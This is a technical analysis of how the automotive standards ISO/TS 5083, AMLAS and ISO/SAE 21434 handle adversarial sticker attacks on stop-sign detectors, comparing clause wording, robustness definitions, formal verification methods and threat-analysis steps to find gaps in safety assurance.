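Apart from the definition, the contents list points to four places where cybersecurity enters or is likely to: the application of other standards (5.7), the safety principles (5.8, with Annex D), cybersecurity monitoring (9.2.3) and the requirements on operation (9.3). The fullest public account of these clauses is PlaxidityX's *New ISO/TS 5083 Safety Standard Highlights Linkage between Cybersecurity and Functional Safety*, a blog post of March 2026. PlaxidityX sells cybersecurity software to carmakers and benefits if the document sounds strict, but the post's clause numbers match the contents list, which suggests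 the writer had the full text.

The contents list is also a clue to how binding each clause is. Clauses 6 to 9 have nine subclauses headed "Requirements and recommendations", one for each topic, while clause 5 has none.

| Place | What PlaxidityX reports | What the contents list suggests about its force |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7, application of other standards | ISO/SAE 21434 is mandatory | Descriptive, since clause 5 has no requirements subclause |
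| 5.8 and Annex D, safety principles | The ADS must use strategies against threats so that cybersecurity risk is not unreasonable | Descriptive; the annex is informative |
| 9.2.3, cybersecurity monitoring | Continuous monitoring and vulnerability analysis | General text that leads up to 9.3 |
| 9.3, requirements on operation | Detecting abnormal operation, coordinating the two kinds of monitoring, managing changes | Requirements and recommendations |

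The contents list is indirect evidence, because ISO could have put a "shall" requirement in clause 5. But the published text does contradict PlaxidityX on ISO/SAE 21434. Clause 2 reads, in full, "There are no normative references in this document", so ISO/SAE 21434 cannot be mandatory in the way PlaxidityX describes. ISO may recommend it in 5.7 or describe how it fits in.

The safety principles in ISO/TS 5083 probably include security. One of the twelve principles in the industry white paper it grew out of was called "Security", and PlaxidityX's summary is consistent with this. Such a principle would give an assessor a reason to ask about attacks, but it would not tell a team which attacks to test.

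No heading in clauses 6, 7 or 8 of ISO/TS 5083 contains the word "cybersecurity". A requirement for adversarial robustness would be most useful in these clauses, because they cover how a team sets its requirements, designs the system and validates it.

### Do cybersecurity results feed the risk acceptance criteria?

PlaxidityX, however, reports that a manufacturer must include the results of its cybersecurity risk assessment (TARA) when it defines what risk is acceptable. If so, the safety team would have to address attacks on perception from the start of the safety case.

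No public text from ISO confirms the claim. The previews stop before subclause 6.2, which covers the risk acceptance criteria, and PlaxidityX gives no clause number for this claim, although it does for monitoring. Ward, whose company HORIBA MIRA led the British delegation in the working group, doesn't mention the claim in *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*. He describes the document as building on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, without naming ISO/SAE 21434. His post is short and promotional, so these omissions are only weak evidence against the claim. The claim is plausible because 6.2 has a requirements subclause, but it needs checking against a paid copy.

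Even if the requirement is right, it would be hard to apply. The ISO draft defines a risk acceptance criterion as a criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and gives a maximum number of incidents per hour as an example. Several worked examples listed in the published contents are also quantitative, including one that validates a system by computing collision rates.

For an ordinary hazard, the collision rate is R = λ × p × c, where λ is how often the car meets the condition, p is the probability that the system then fails, and c is the probability that the failure ends in a collision. Suppose a car meets a stop sign in heavy fog once in 100 hours, misses 1 in 1,000 of these signs, and crashes after 1 in 10 misses. Then R is 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1, or one collision in a million hours, which the team can compare with its criterion.

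For stickers, a team can measure p, much as Eykholt and colleagues did in their drive-by test, and can estimate c. It has no sound basis for estimating λ, because λ depends on how many people attack signs, and that number could rise sharply the week after someone publishes a printable pattern. Two companies could therefore defend values of λ that differ by a factor of a thousand.

A TARA avoids the problem by rating how feasible an attack is instead of how often it happens. Its result therefore can't be used in the formula, and a team would have to write a separate criterion for attacks. A note in the draft allows qualitative criteria, so the team could require that no attack with a high feasibility rating may lead to a collision.

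The draft's definition of "reasonably foreseeable" raises a similar difficulty. An event qualifies if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Stickers on a sign are clearly possible, but a manufacturer could argue that they have no measurable rate, since most published attacks are experiments by researchers. If ISO uses this term in its requirements to decide which events a team must consider, a safety team could exclude attacks without breaking any rule. It could no longer do so once attacks on real roads became common enough to measure.

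### Monitoring after release

Clause 9 separates field monitoring, which includes data collection, from cybersecurity monitoring related to the safety of ADSs. A road sign altered with stickers is more likely to show up in field monitoring, although the note on the driving environment assigns it to cybersecurity.

The products PlaxidityX offers for clause 9 illustrate the difficulty. One blocks unauthorised commands on the vehicle's internal networks, and another checks third-party software against databases of known vulnerabilities. Neither is likely to detect a sticker attack, because a sticker sends no command and a weakness in a company's own trained model would rarely have an entry in such a database. PlaxidityX also offers to flag manipulated sensor data, but in this case the data are genuine because the camera has accurately recorded a sign with stickers on it.

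The vehicle's safety mechanisms may not react either. In the published definitions, an automated vehicle starts its fallback, which usually ends in a controlled stop, after a system failure that affects driving or when it leaves its ODD. If a model misreads a stop sign as a speed limit sign with high confidence, it signals neither condition. At level 3, the person in the car has to take over only when the system requests it or after an evident failure, and this error would probably cause neither.

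Field monitoring has a better chance of catching an attack on perception because ISO defines an incident as any event that caused or could have caused harm, including near misses, or any anomaly that could cause harm later. By that definition, a car that drives past a stop sign without hitting anyone has had an incident, whatever the reason. A safety engineer who reviews the recording may notice the stickers on the sign. The engineer would then have to pass the case to colleagues who deal with attackers, so the coordination that PlaxidityX reports in 9.3.1 would matter a good deal.

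### What the 2019 white paper said about adversarial attacks

ISO/TS 5083 grew out of *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), an industry white paper that explicitly discussed crafted inputs. Eleven companies, including BMW, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu, published it in July 2019, and Mercedes-Benz (2019) presented it as an industry-wide definition of safety. The paper sets out methods for building and testing level 3 and level 4 systems, and was written partly in the hope that a standard would follow.

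They wrote that a manufacturer that dealt with both functional insufficiencies and electronic faults could "declare the automated system safe without manipulation", but that neither ISO 26262 nor the early version of ISO 21448 covered manipulation.

The chapter on cybersecurity explains why safety methods cannot be relied on against attackers. Safety engineers deal with accidents and random events, while security engineers deal with creative and determined people. Safety engineers often use a cyclic redundancy check, a short checksum sent with the data, to detect corruption caused by faults. An attacker can change the data and compute a new checksum to match, so security engineers use cryptographic methods instead. Similarly, testing a sign detector in fog and dirt does not show how well it will withstand a deliberate attack.

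The security measures in that chapter mostly protect electronics, through encryption, access control and software that a device verifies at startup. These do nothing against a sticker that fools the perception system. Another measure, comparing several kinds of sensor, could help because an attacker would have to fool them all at once. It works better for pedestrians, whom a lidar can also detect, than for the printed face of a sign. For signs, a map that records where the stop signs are might help more.

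The chapter doesn't mention attacks on neural networks. Wood and colleagues cover these in an appendix on using deep neural networks in safety-related parts of the vehicle. They list measurable properties that a team should derive from its safety goals, including "Robustness of a DNN against perturbations and, in particular, adversarial attacks". A separate entry covers the network's ability to generalise to unseen data within the ODD. The list therefore distinguishes attacks from unfamiliar but non-adversarial data, which the headings of ISO/PAS 8800 do not. It doesn't specify an attack strength or a pass mark, and the appendix opens with a disclaimer that it offers potential solutions, not a complete one. The robustness entry is still the most direct statement on adversarial attacks in this line of documents.

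Later, the same appendix treats attacks differently. Its examples of environmental attributes that a dataset for detecting pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles should cover include "adversarial perturbations", along with weather, lighting and occlusions. This makes an attack look like another road condition for which a team collects enough samples.

Unlike fog, an adversarial pattern is crafted to fool a particular network. After engineers retrain the network, the old attack images may no longer fool it, and it will have weaknesses that no image in the dataset exposes. A team that followed only the advice on datasets would be treating attacks as a form of distribution shift. To measure the robustness that Wood and colleagues list earlier, the team would have to attack each new version of the model.

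### What survived in the ISO documents

ISO/TR 4804 followed the white paper closely. Its Annex B has the same title as the white paper's appendix on using deep neural networks to implement safety-related elements. The annex is 12 pages long and the appendix about 18, so some material may have been cut, though the page formats differ. ISO's free sample ends in the definitions, so it doesn't show whether the annex kept the entry on adversarial attacks. The report never contained requirements, and ISO withdrew it on 29 April 2025.

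Comparing the headings of the three documents gives an idea of how the place of security changed.

| Subject | White paper (2019) | ISO/TR 4804 (2020) | ISO/TS 5083 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Safety First for Automated Driving | Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems | Safety for automated driving systems |
| Security in development | Automotive Cybersecurity | ISO/SAE 21434 - Automotive cybersecurity | No heading of its own |
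| Principles | The Twelve Principles of Automated Driving | Principles of safety and cybersecurity for automated driving | Safety principles for ADS |
| Security in operation | Security Monitoring and Updates | Cybersecurity monitoring and updates | Cybersecurity monitoring related to safety of ADSs |
| Neural networks and AI | Using Deep Neural Networks to Implement Safety-Related Elements | Using deep neural networks to implement safety-related elements | Safety for artificial intelligence (AI) |

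The word "cybersecurity" is in the title of ISO/TR 4804 (2020), but not in the title of ISO/TS 5083 (2025), where it remains in only one heading. The foreword of ISO/TS 5083 nevertheless lists the connections to cybersecurity as a main change. This can be consistent with the change in wording, because ISO/TR 4804 treated safety and cybersecurity side by side, while ISO/TS 5083 is about safety and refers to cybersecurity where the two overlap.

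The wording on cybersecurity also narrowed during drafting. In March 2023, Simkin described the draft scope as outlining cybersecurity considerations "throughout all described steps". The published scope reads only "it outlines cybersecurity considerations". Annex B also lost the word "cybersecurity" from its title, by the draft of November 2024 at the latest. Simkin may have been paraphrasing, but two cuts to the cybersecurity wording make it less likely that the changes were purely editorial.

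Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 is 17 pages long, and the contents list shows no headings within it. It probably contains little about crafted inputs. The annex applies ISO/PAS 8800, which has no heading on attacks, and in the foreword ISO lists "further considerations of artificial intelligence safety" and the connections to cybersecurity as separate changes. However, the white paper's appendix did cover adversarial attacks, and some of that text may have been kept. The annex could well include a paragraph on them, though only as guidance.

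If Annex B does leave attacks out, the cybersecurity and safety teams could each reasonably believe that the other is responsible for them. Under the note on the driving environment, the stickered sign belongs to the cybersecurity team, whose usual measures do not improve a classifier. The engineers who could improve it, by training and testing it on crafted inputs, work from an annex that is called "Safety" and builds on a document with no visible requirement about attackers. The cybersecurity team could not easily rely on specialised standards either. In August 2025, Wooderson and colleagues described the standards on AI security, including ISO/IEC 27090 on threats to AI systems, as still in early development.

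### The revision

ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 "to be revised" on 1 December 2025, seven months after publication. The catalogue entry lists no reason and no planned changes on security or AI. Annex B will probably have to change in any case, because ISO is also replacing ISO/PAS 8800. The revised annex could come out before the later parts on machine learning that it is supposed to apply.

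## What does AMLAS mean by robustness, and does it include attacks?

AMLAS requires an argument that a model is robust, but its definition of robustness describes distribution shift. Engineers may add a claim about inputs crafted to fool the model, and they have good reason to for a car's perception model, but the guidance doesn't require one. The closest requirement is in the final stage, where the team must consider faulty inputs to the model, including any caused by "adversarial behaviours".

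Anyone can check the wording of AMLAS, unlike that of the ISO clauses. Version 1, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), uses "shall" for required elements, and notes and examples only for clarification. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a later journal article by the same six people, restates the method and applies it to a stop-sign detector. Readers can use that example to see where in the method a crafted sticker would belong.

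### From a vehicle hazard to a deployed model

AMLAS covers a single machine-learned component and focuses on supervised learning from a fixed set of labelled data. Each of its six stages ends with an argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical notation that gives every box a code. G marks a goal, which is a claim the team has to support, S a strategy for splitting a claim into smaller ones, A an assumption, and J a justification.

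| Stage | What the team does | Claim at the top of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out which of the vehicle's safety requirements fall to the component | The component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment (G1.1) |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translates those into measurable requirements on the model | The model, as developed, satisfies the allocated requirements (G2.1) |
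| 3. Data management | Specifies, collects and checks three separate datasets | The data are sufficient (G3.1) |
| 4. Model learning | Trains candidate models, tests them and selects one | The development of the model is sufficient (G4.1) |
| 5. Model verification | Tests the model, or proves properties of it, independently of its developers | The model satisfies each safety requirement (G5.1) |
| 6. Model deployment | Puts the model into the vehicle and tests the combination | The deployed component still satisfies the allocated requirements (G6.1) |

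The team can return to an earlier stage at any time, for example to collect more data when verification in fog goes badly. Most of the later work depends on the list of safety requirements from Stage 2. The data requirements follow from this list, the trained model has to satisfy it, and the team shall carry out at least one verification activity for every requirement on it. A requirement about attackers would therefore oblige the team to produce evidence about them. Without one, the later stages require very little work on attacks.

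### How Stage 2 defines robustness

Under Stage 2, the safety requirements for the model "shall always include requirements for performance and robustness". Note 8 defines performance as quantitative measures such as classification accuracy, and robustness as the model's ability to perform well on inputs that are "different but similar" to the training data. The note lists two sources of difference, environmental uncertainty (such as flooded roads) and variability in the system (such as a failed sensor).

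Both of these are distribution shift, because nobody causes them in order to defeat a neural network. A stop sign with an attacker's stickers on it is also "different but similar" to the training images, so the definition does not exclude it. But the definition is much weaker than adversarial robustness, because Note 8 does not describe a set of inputs or an attacker who chooses the worst of them. A team can meet it by showing good average performance over varied images.

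Note 11 suggests writing a robustness requirement by listing the ways in which inputs can vary. They can vary within the domain, such as in patients' ethnicity, or because of external factors, such as the limits of a sensor. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest drawing on "knowledge of the technologies used and their inherent failure modes", but give no example of such a failure mode. Sensitivity to crafted patterns is a well-documented failure mode of neural networks, so a safety engineer who knows the research could include it here.

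Note 9 lists "point robustness to perturbations" as one of the measures a team can translate a safety goal into. A model has point robustness if its answer for a particular input stays the same under every change up to a given size, including changes chosen by an attacker. The guidance therefore allows a requirement that covers attacks within that size, although the example requirements that follow are about lighting conditions and a person's pose.

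Note 9 also says that a team should not count all errors alike, because misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph. This distinction matters more under attack than in ordinary driving. Test data can show how often each misreading happens by accident, but an attacker will pick the dangerous one, however rare it is in that data.

### When a security requirement counts as a safety requirement

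AMLAS gives security and interpretability as examples of the many requirements on a machine-learned component that are not about safety. Its main text recommends limiting the safety requirements to those that affect the system's operational safety. Under Note 7, security and usability requirements count as safety requirements only if they "influence the safety criticality of the ML output".

For a perception model, Note 7 mostly brings security into scope rather than leaving it to someone else. A requirement to keep recognising stop signs after an attacker has put stickers on them easily passes the test, because the model's output determines whether the car stops. A requirement to protect customers' video recordings would fail, because a leak does not change what the model detects.

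Notes 7 and 8 allow a team to include attacks in two ways. The team can treat a crafted sticker as another input that is "different but similar" and write a robustness requirement for it, or it can write a security requirement and justify it by its effect on safety. Neither is mandatory, because notes cannot impose requirements and Note 7 only filters requirements that someone has already proposed. A team can satisfy the "shall" sentence about robustness with requirements on lighting and pose alone.

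Two companies could therefore follow AMLAS with equal care and both claim in their safety cases that their detector is robust, even if only one has evidence about attacks. To tell them apart, an assessor would have to read the robustness requirements, which the pattern attaches to the claim as context.

### The argument pattern and its open branch

The Stage 2 pattern, slightly simplified, has this structure:

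- G2.1: the model, as developed, satisfies the safety requirements allocated to the component.
  - G2.3: the requirements on the model are a valid development of the allocated ones.
  - G2.2: the model satisfies the requirements on it. Strategy S2.2 divides this claim by type of requirement.
    - G2.4: the model satisfies the performance requirements.
    - G2.5: the model satisfies the robustness requirements.
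    - An open branch for other types of requirement.

Under G2.4 and G2.5, the team makes a separate claim for each requirement and supports it with evidence from Stage 5. A diamond under S2.2 marks the branch of the argument that still needs development. Hawkins and colleagues explain that this branch may include other types of requirement, such as interpretability, "where these requirements are relevant to the system safety requirements".

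A claim about crafted inputs would fit in this branch, though how to word it is a separate problem. The guidance doesn't require such a claim, or ask a team to record why it left the branch empty. An empty branch can therefore mean that the team considered attacks and found them irrelevant, or that nobody thought of them. The 2025 article gives the branch even less prominence. Paterson and colleagues call performance and robustness the minimum and mention no other type when they explain S2.2.

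Justification J2.1 should explain the scope of the requirements on the model and identify any allocated requirement that they do not fully capture. If the vehicle-level team had asked for a detector that withstands tampering, and the machine-learning team had written only weather requirements, the gap should appear in J2.1, and the system safety process would then have to deal with it. This works only if the vehicle-level team has asked for resistance to tampering.

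### Why an attack missed upstream tends to stay missed

Stage 1 starts from safety requirements that the vehicle-level team has already written, as in ISO/PAS 8800. Assumption A1.1 in the Stage 1 pattern is that the system safety process has identified the safety requirements allocated to the component. Hawkins and colleagues place the evidence for this in the safety case for the overall system.

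The division is sensible, because the people who train a sign detector should not decide how many missed stop signs are acceptable. However, it also allows a complete argument to omit attacks. If the vehicle-level team has overlooked tampering, every claim from G1.1 downwards can still have good evidence, and an assessor who reads only the component's safety case can object only to the assumption.

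This could plausibly happen with cars. The 2021 guidance is not meant to be used on its own, and the companion documents it names as examples include the early version of ISO 21448 but no cybersecurity standard. Paterson and colleagues repeat in 2025 that AMLAS has to be combined with guidance on the wider system, and give as examples ISO 21448 and SACE, the University of York's guidance on the safety of autonomous systems in complex environments. The scope of ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. A carmaker that follows this advice and chooses ISO 21448 would therefore derive its requirements from a process that leaves attackers out, and then assume under A1.1 that those requirements are correct.

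Several "shall" statements in Stage 2 could still bring an attack back in:

- **Analysis of outputs.** The team analyses the model's outputs for safety and reports any new failure modes to the vehicle-level team. "Speed limit sign" in place of "stop sign" is a possible output whatever causes it, so the analysis will probably list it. The risk rating depends on the causes that people have in mind, and if those are fog and dirt, they may rate the error as rare.
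- **Emergent behaviour.** This is behaviour of the component that nobody could identify at system level. If it may contribute to a hazard, the team has to write requirements to prevent it. A detector's weakness to stickers seems to qualify, which would make this the strongest lever in Stage 2. But the team has to discover the weakness first.
- **Explicit assumptions.** The team has to state the assumptions it makes about the system and its environment. "Nobody has tampered with the signs" is such an assumption, but engineers rarely write down an assumption that they have not noticed making.

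The third affects Stage 6, where the team has to monitor key assumptions throughout operation and mitigate the risk if one fails. A team that recorded the assumption about tampering and considered it key would have to explain how a car could tell a tampered sign from a dirty one.

Paterson and colleagues add a slower route, offline monitoring, in which people look after deployment for changes in the world that make the safety requirements themselves unsuitable. They report that problems in using an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer led to a review of its original hazard analysis. A published attack on sign detectors could prompt the same kind of review.

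### The stop-sign example

Hawkins had used the 2025 article's stop-sign detector a few months earlier in his BSI guide to ISO/PAS 8800, with the same numbers and the same table of conditions. The overlap reflects AMLAS's link to the standard. Paterson and colleagues list automotive guidance among the work that AMLAS has supported, and they cite the ISO/PAS 8800 project as the example.

The article shows where the safety requirements come from. The team can set the acceptable number of missed stop signs by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, and it estimates how many signs the car will meet per 1,000 miles. It then works out how many frames will show each sign and how many detections the decision software needs before the car brakes. The distance at which this must happen depends on the car's assumed top speed and its worst braking performance on a bad road. The results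 are three requirements on the component:

- SR1: it "shall correctly detect any stop sign present on the planned path", in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign exists within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability that it identifies a stop sign on the planned route where none exists shall be less than 1% in each frame.
- SR3: it shall detect stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

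Read literally, SR1 already covers the attack, because "any stop sign" includes one with stickers on it. A detector that misses one stickered sign in most frames violates SR1, unless the 95% is an average over all signs, which the wording also allows.

SR2 is similarly ambiguous. Paterson and colleagues mention trees and advertising boards as objects that a detector might mistake for a stop sign. An attacker could print a poster designed to cause this mistake. The poster would add almost nothing to the probability of a false detection over all the frames of ordinary driving, but the probability could be close to 1 for the cars that pass it. A 1% limit "in each frame" has no clear meaning until the team states which frames the limit covers.

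In Stage 2, the team turns these into requirements on the model. The first, MLR1, is that the mean average precision in detecting a stop sign shall be no less than 0.90. This single score represents all three component requirements. Because it is an average over a test set, it does not preserve the stricter reading of SR1, under which every sign counts separately. A reviewer should object to claim G2.3, that the new requirements are a valid development of the old ones. The usual evidence for G2.3 is expert review or simulation, so the objection depends on an expert thinking of it.

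The second requirement on the model, MLR2, covers robustness. It requires the score of 0.90 to hold over the same six features as in Hawkins's guide. A stickered sign on a clear day has a value for each of these features.

| Feature | Number of values | Value for a stickered sign on a clear day |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 4 | none |
| Fog | 4 | none |
| Glare angle | 4 | none |
| Ambient light | 3 | normal |
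| Obscuration of the sign | 3 | none or 10% |
| Damage to the sign | 3 | none or minor |

The table has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. (An example in the 2021 guidance, with 43 types of sign, has 16,856.) The person labelling the image must describe the stickers as 10% obscuration, minor damage or both, so on a clear day the attack falls into one of three combinations. Each of these also contains ordinary images, such as a dented sign or one partly behind a branch.

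The problem is that a single combination can cover a huge number of different cases. Suppose an engineer divides the sign into a 10 by 10 grid and covers ten squares, each with a black or a white sticker. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ ways to do this, and all of them are listed in the table as 10% obscuration. Most of these patterns are probably harmless, but an attacker needs only one that works and can search for it with a computer. A photograph of a branch in front of the sign is enough to satisfy the data requirement for that combination.

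The team identifies the six features by analysing where the car will operate and which conditions are known or expected to affect the detector, and sets limits for them with domain experts. In the safety argument, the team must also justify why these features are sufficient. When reviewing that justification, an assessor could ask why the table has no entry for tampering, much as they could under the broader clauses of ISO/PAS 8800.

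The later stages of the example check the data against the table. Since the images come from Germany, the team removes signs that do not apply on UK roads, and adds synthetic images because too few show heavy rain. These checks can reveal a missing kind of weather but not missing attacks, because no row of the table describes attacks.

For verification, the team adds images at the extremes of each range and combinations that are hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The team would not include stickers crafted to fool the model as a case that is hard for human drivers, since people can still read the sign. It might include them as a case that defeated an earlier system, if the experts had followed the research on attacks.

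### Every mention of attacks, perturbations and security

The words "attack" and "malicious" appear in neither text. The related terms appear in the following places.

| Text | Place | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Stage 2, main text | Security as a type of requirement to include only if it affects safety | Recommendation |
| 2021 | Stage 2, Note 7 | When a security requirement counts as a safety requirement | Note |
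| 2021 | Stage 2, Note 9 | Point robustness to perturbations as a possible measure | Note |
| 2021 | Stage 5, main text | Robustness to small changes regarded as noise | Explanation |
| 2021 | Stage 5, main text | Independent testing under adverse conditions or signal perturbations | Requirement, for the robustness requirements already on the list |
| 2021 | Stage 5, Note 35 | Limits of proofs about small pixel changes | Note |
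| 2021 | Stage 5, Examples 36, 40 and 41 | Proofs that no change within a region alters the answer | Examples |
| 2021 | Stage 6, main text | Erroneous inputs, which may be due to adversarial behaviours | Requirement to consider and record erroneous inputs |
| 2025 | Description of the use case | Environmental perturbations as part of the range of inputs | Explanation |
| 2025 | Stage 5, main text | Collecting verification data with an "adversarial mindset" | Recommendation |
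| 2025 | Stage 5, main text | Proofs about small perturbations | Explanation |
| 2025 | Stage 5, use case | Fog as a perturbation | Worked example |

A word search will also find two misleading matches. "Generative adversarial network" appears in an example on synthetic driving scenes and refers to a technique for producing realistic images, which has nothing to do with attacks on a car. The phrase "adversarial robustness" occurs once in the 2021 guidance, where the reference list includes it in the title of a paper on the verification tool DeepSafe.

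Stages 3 and 4 of the 2021 guidance mention none of these terms, but one idea in Stage 3 would help against attackers. The team collects verification data to test the model "to breaking point" and hides these data from the developers, who could otherwise fix those particular images and leave the general weakness in place. Old attack images have the same problem as test data once engineers have trained a detector on them. However, AMLAS has the team look for "realistic ways in which the model may fail" in operation, and doesn't require anyone to compute inputs that make the particular model fail.

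Stage 4 requires a log of the main design choices and their effect on performance or robustness, and a note warns that the two can conflict. Stage 4 doesn't mention adversarial training, the technique that creates this conflict most directly.

In their 2025 article, Paterson and colleagues use "adversarial mindset" to describe the attitude they want from the people who collect verification data. The data should be challenging, over-represent problematic but realistic cases, and stay "within the intent of the system". A tester could reasonably think this includes putting stickers on a sign, but the advice comes without a threat model or a measure of success, and the examples that follow are about weather and obscured signs.

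### Point robustness and formal verification in Stage 5

Under the verification pattern, each requirement needs testing, formal verification or both. Formal verification matters more for attacks, because testing only samples the inputs.

Hawkins and colleagues describe local robustness. For a model f, an image x and a size ε, this property requires that f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ whose pixels all differ from those of x by no more than ε. A proof of this property covers every such x′, including any that an attacker could find, but only for the images x on which somebody has run the proof.

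Hawkins and colleagues see limited value in this kind of evidence. According to Note 35, knowing that a network is robust to pixel changes of less than 0.06 in one image is little help in judging its robustness in rain. That is fair, because rain changes an image in ways that a limit on each pixel doesn't capture well. But such a limit is close to the right threat model for an attacker who can alter the image on its way from the camera. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.06 is about 15 of the 255 brightness steps, enough to include the faint alterations that people tend to overlook. The note doesn't consider the value of the evidence against an attacker.

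The same proof is of little use against stickers, because a white sticker on red paint changes the green and blue values of the pixels it covers by far more than 0.06 and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. A proof against stickers would have to hold for a different set of changes, such as all patterns that cover up to a tenth of the sign.

DeepSafe comes closer to the stop-sign attack in one respect, because it checks targeted robustness, meaning that no input in a region leads to one specific wrong answer. Eykholt and colleagues wanted such an answer, with the stop sign classified as a speed limit sign. The example in the guidance concerns turn advisories for an unmanned aircraft.

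Paterson and colleagues (2025) note that formal methods take a lot of computation and do not yet scale to many networks in industrial use, so a carmaker may be unable to apply them to its real detector. They also repeat that small pixel changes may not be meaningful for safety. Like Hawkins in his BSI guide, they turn to DeepCert, with ε as an amount of fog. The proof then holds for every fog level up to ε on the images in the verification set. This is strong evidence for weather, but it does not cover an attacker with stickers, who can change the image in far more ways than a single fog level describes. Paterson and colleagues also point to a method for proving that a detector does not miss an object under small variations in the input, which again depends on how the team defines the variations.

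### "Adversarial behaviours" in Stage 6

Only one of AMLAS's required elements mentions an adversary, and it concerns integrating the model into the vehicle. Activity 15 of the 2021 guidance requires the team to account for erroneous inputs during integration and record them in an erroneous behaviour log. The guidance lists three possible sources of these inputs: disturbances elsewhere in the system, a complicated operating environment and "adversarial behaviours".

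The context suggests that AMLAS counts a stickered sign as an erroneous input, even though the camera records it accurately. AMLAS lists the operating environment as a source of erroneous inputs, and the example that follows is a pedestrian hidden behind other objects, where the camera is also working correctly. On this reading, a team that follows AMLAS has to consider crafted signs, because AMLAS also lists adversaries as a cause of erroneous inputs.

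The requirement also affects the Stage 6 pattern, where claim G6.6 is that the vehicle's design takes account of the behaviour in the log. The team must justify that it has identified enough such behaviour. Two further claims are that the system would detect any such behaviour that could violate a safety requirement (G6.8) and would respond acceptably (G6.9), for example through redundancy or a safe degraded mode. An assessor could use these claims to ask what happens when the car meets a tampered sign.

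The requirement is weaker than it first appears, for several reasons:

- The team has to consider and record erroneous inputs. It does not have to measure how the model performs on them, so a log entry that hands crafted signs to the cybersecurity team might be enough.
- The explanation of G6.6 refers to erroneous inputs "from the rest of the system". This fits a hacked sensor better than an object at the roadside.
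- The team also has to predict the model's erroneous outputs, drawing on its earlier tests. If those tests contained no attacks, the predictions are unlikely to include any.
- The suggested defences suit accidents. One is to ignore gaps of a few frames in the detection of a pedestrian, but the effect of stickers can last much longer than that. Another is to check statistically that inputs are close to the training data, and a stop sign with a few stickers on it may well pass such a check.

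The sentence is missing from the 2025 article. Paterson and colleagues replace the erroneous behaviour log with a log of deployment assumptions about the hardware, sensors and software libraries. They also ask the team to record assumptions about "the input distribution likely to be encountered" and ways to recognise when the component is outside its safe scope. These requirements are worded in terms of distribution shift. They do not explain the change, and may simply have wanted to focus the stage on deployment. An engineer who learns AMLAS from the article will not see the only required element that mentions an adversary.

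### Current versions and extensions

AMLAS has a newer version than the 2021 text. According to the University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022), the Microsoft Visio tool for working through the process follows version 1.1. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Download AMLAS* page offers the guidance without a version number. Anyone relying on Activity 15 in a contract or assessment should check that their copy includes the sentence about adversarial behaviours.

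The tool could also make it harder to add an argument about attacks. York limited how far users can change or extend the arguments and processes in this first version, so a team that wants its own claim in the open branch may have to draw it outside the tool.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy presents AMLAS as part of a suite of methods, but its AMLAS page mentions no extension to security. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* extends AMLAS to healthcare. It adds actions for manufacturers, such as identifying the full range of hazards before Stage 1, which would make assumption A1.1 safer to rely on. It keeps the scope and definitions of AMLAS, so the meaning of robustness doesn't change.

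For more detail on the first and last stages, the 2021 guidance refers readers to *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, an online page from York's programme in which Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson set out the machine-learning lifecycle. They see the central challenge of verification as ensuring that the model performs well on new inputs, and they do not discuss attackers. They recommend monitoring a model's output with a separate, more trustworthy component, which could catch a misread sign if it did not depend on the same camera image. They also want the wider system to tolerate "the occasional incorrect output", but an attacker's sticker produces the same incorrect output in car after car until somebody removes it.

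In 2025, Paterson and colleagues described plans to apply AMLAS to larger real-world deployments, extend it to other kinds of machine learning, such as reinforcement learning, and provide assurance throughout a system's life. These plans do not include security.

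## Does automotive cybersecurity engineering cover crafted inputs to a perception model?

Automotive cybersecurity engineering can cover crafted inputs, but a company can follow ISO/SAE 21434 correctly and still do very little about them. The standard's definitions are wide enough to include a sticker on a stop sign. How much the company does about such an attack depends on how feasible its team rates it. The standard gives three example rating methods, and two of them always give the lowest feasibility rating to an attack that needs physical access.

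The free preview of ISO/SAE 21434 includes the definitions and some of the requirements, but it ends in clause 6, before clause 15 sets out the methods for a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of clause 15 and the annexes, and reproduces the example values. It covers attacks on a car's control units with probes and voltage glitches, so applying its findings to a road sign is an inference.

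### The steps of a TARA

A TARA starts from an item, which ISO defines as one or more components that together implement a function of the vehicle. If the function is stopping at stop signs, the item consists of the camera, the sign detector, the computer that runs the detector and the software that decides to brake. Breier and Hou list seven activities that follow, and the table applies each to a printed sticker on a public stop sign.

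| Activity | What the team does | The sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Asset identification | Lists what has value in the item and the damage that would follow if an attacker compromised it | The detector's output; the car crosses a junction without stopping and hits a pedestrian |
| Threat scenario identification | States how an asset could lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability | The output loses its integrity because somebody has put a printed pattern on the sign |
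| Impact rating | Rates the damage from negligible to severe, separately for safety, finance, operation and privacy | Severe, for safety |
| Attack path analysis | Sets out the attacker's actions in order | Obtain a model, compute a pattern, print it, stick it on the sign |
| Attack feasibility rating | Rates each path from very low to high | Very low to high, depending on the method and the attacker |
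| Risk value determination | Combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Risk treatment decision | Avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk | Depends on the risk value |

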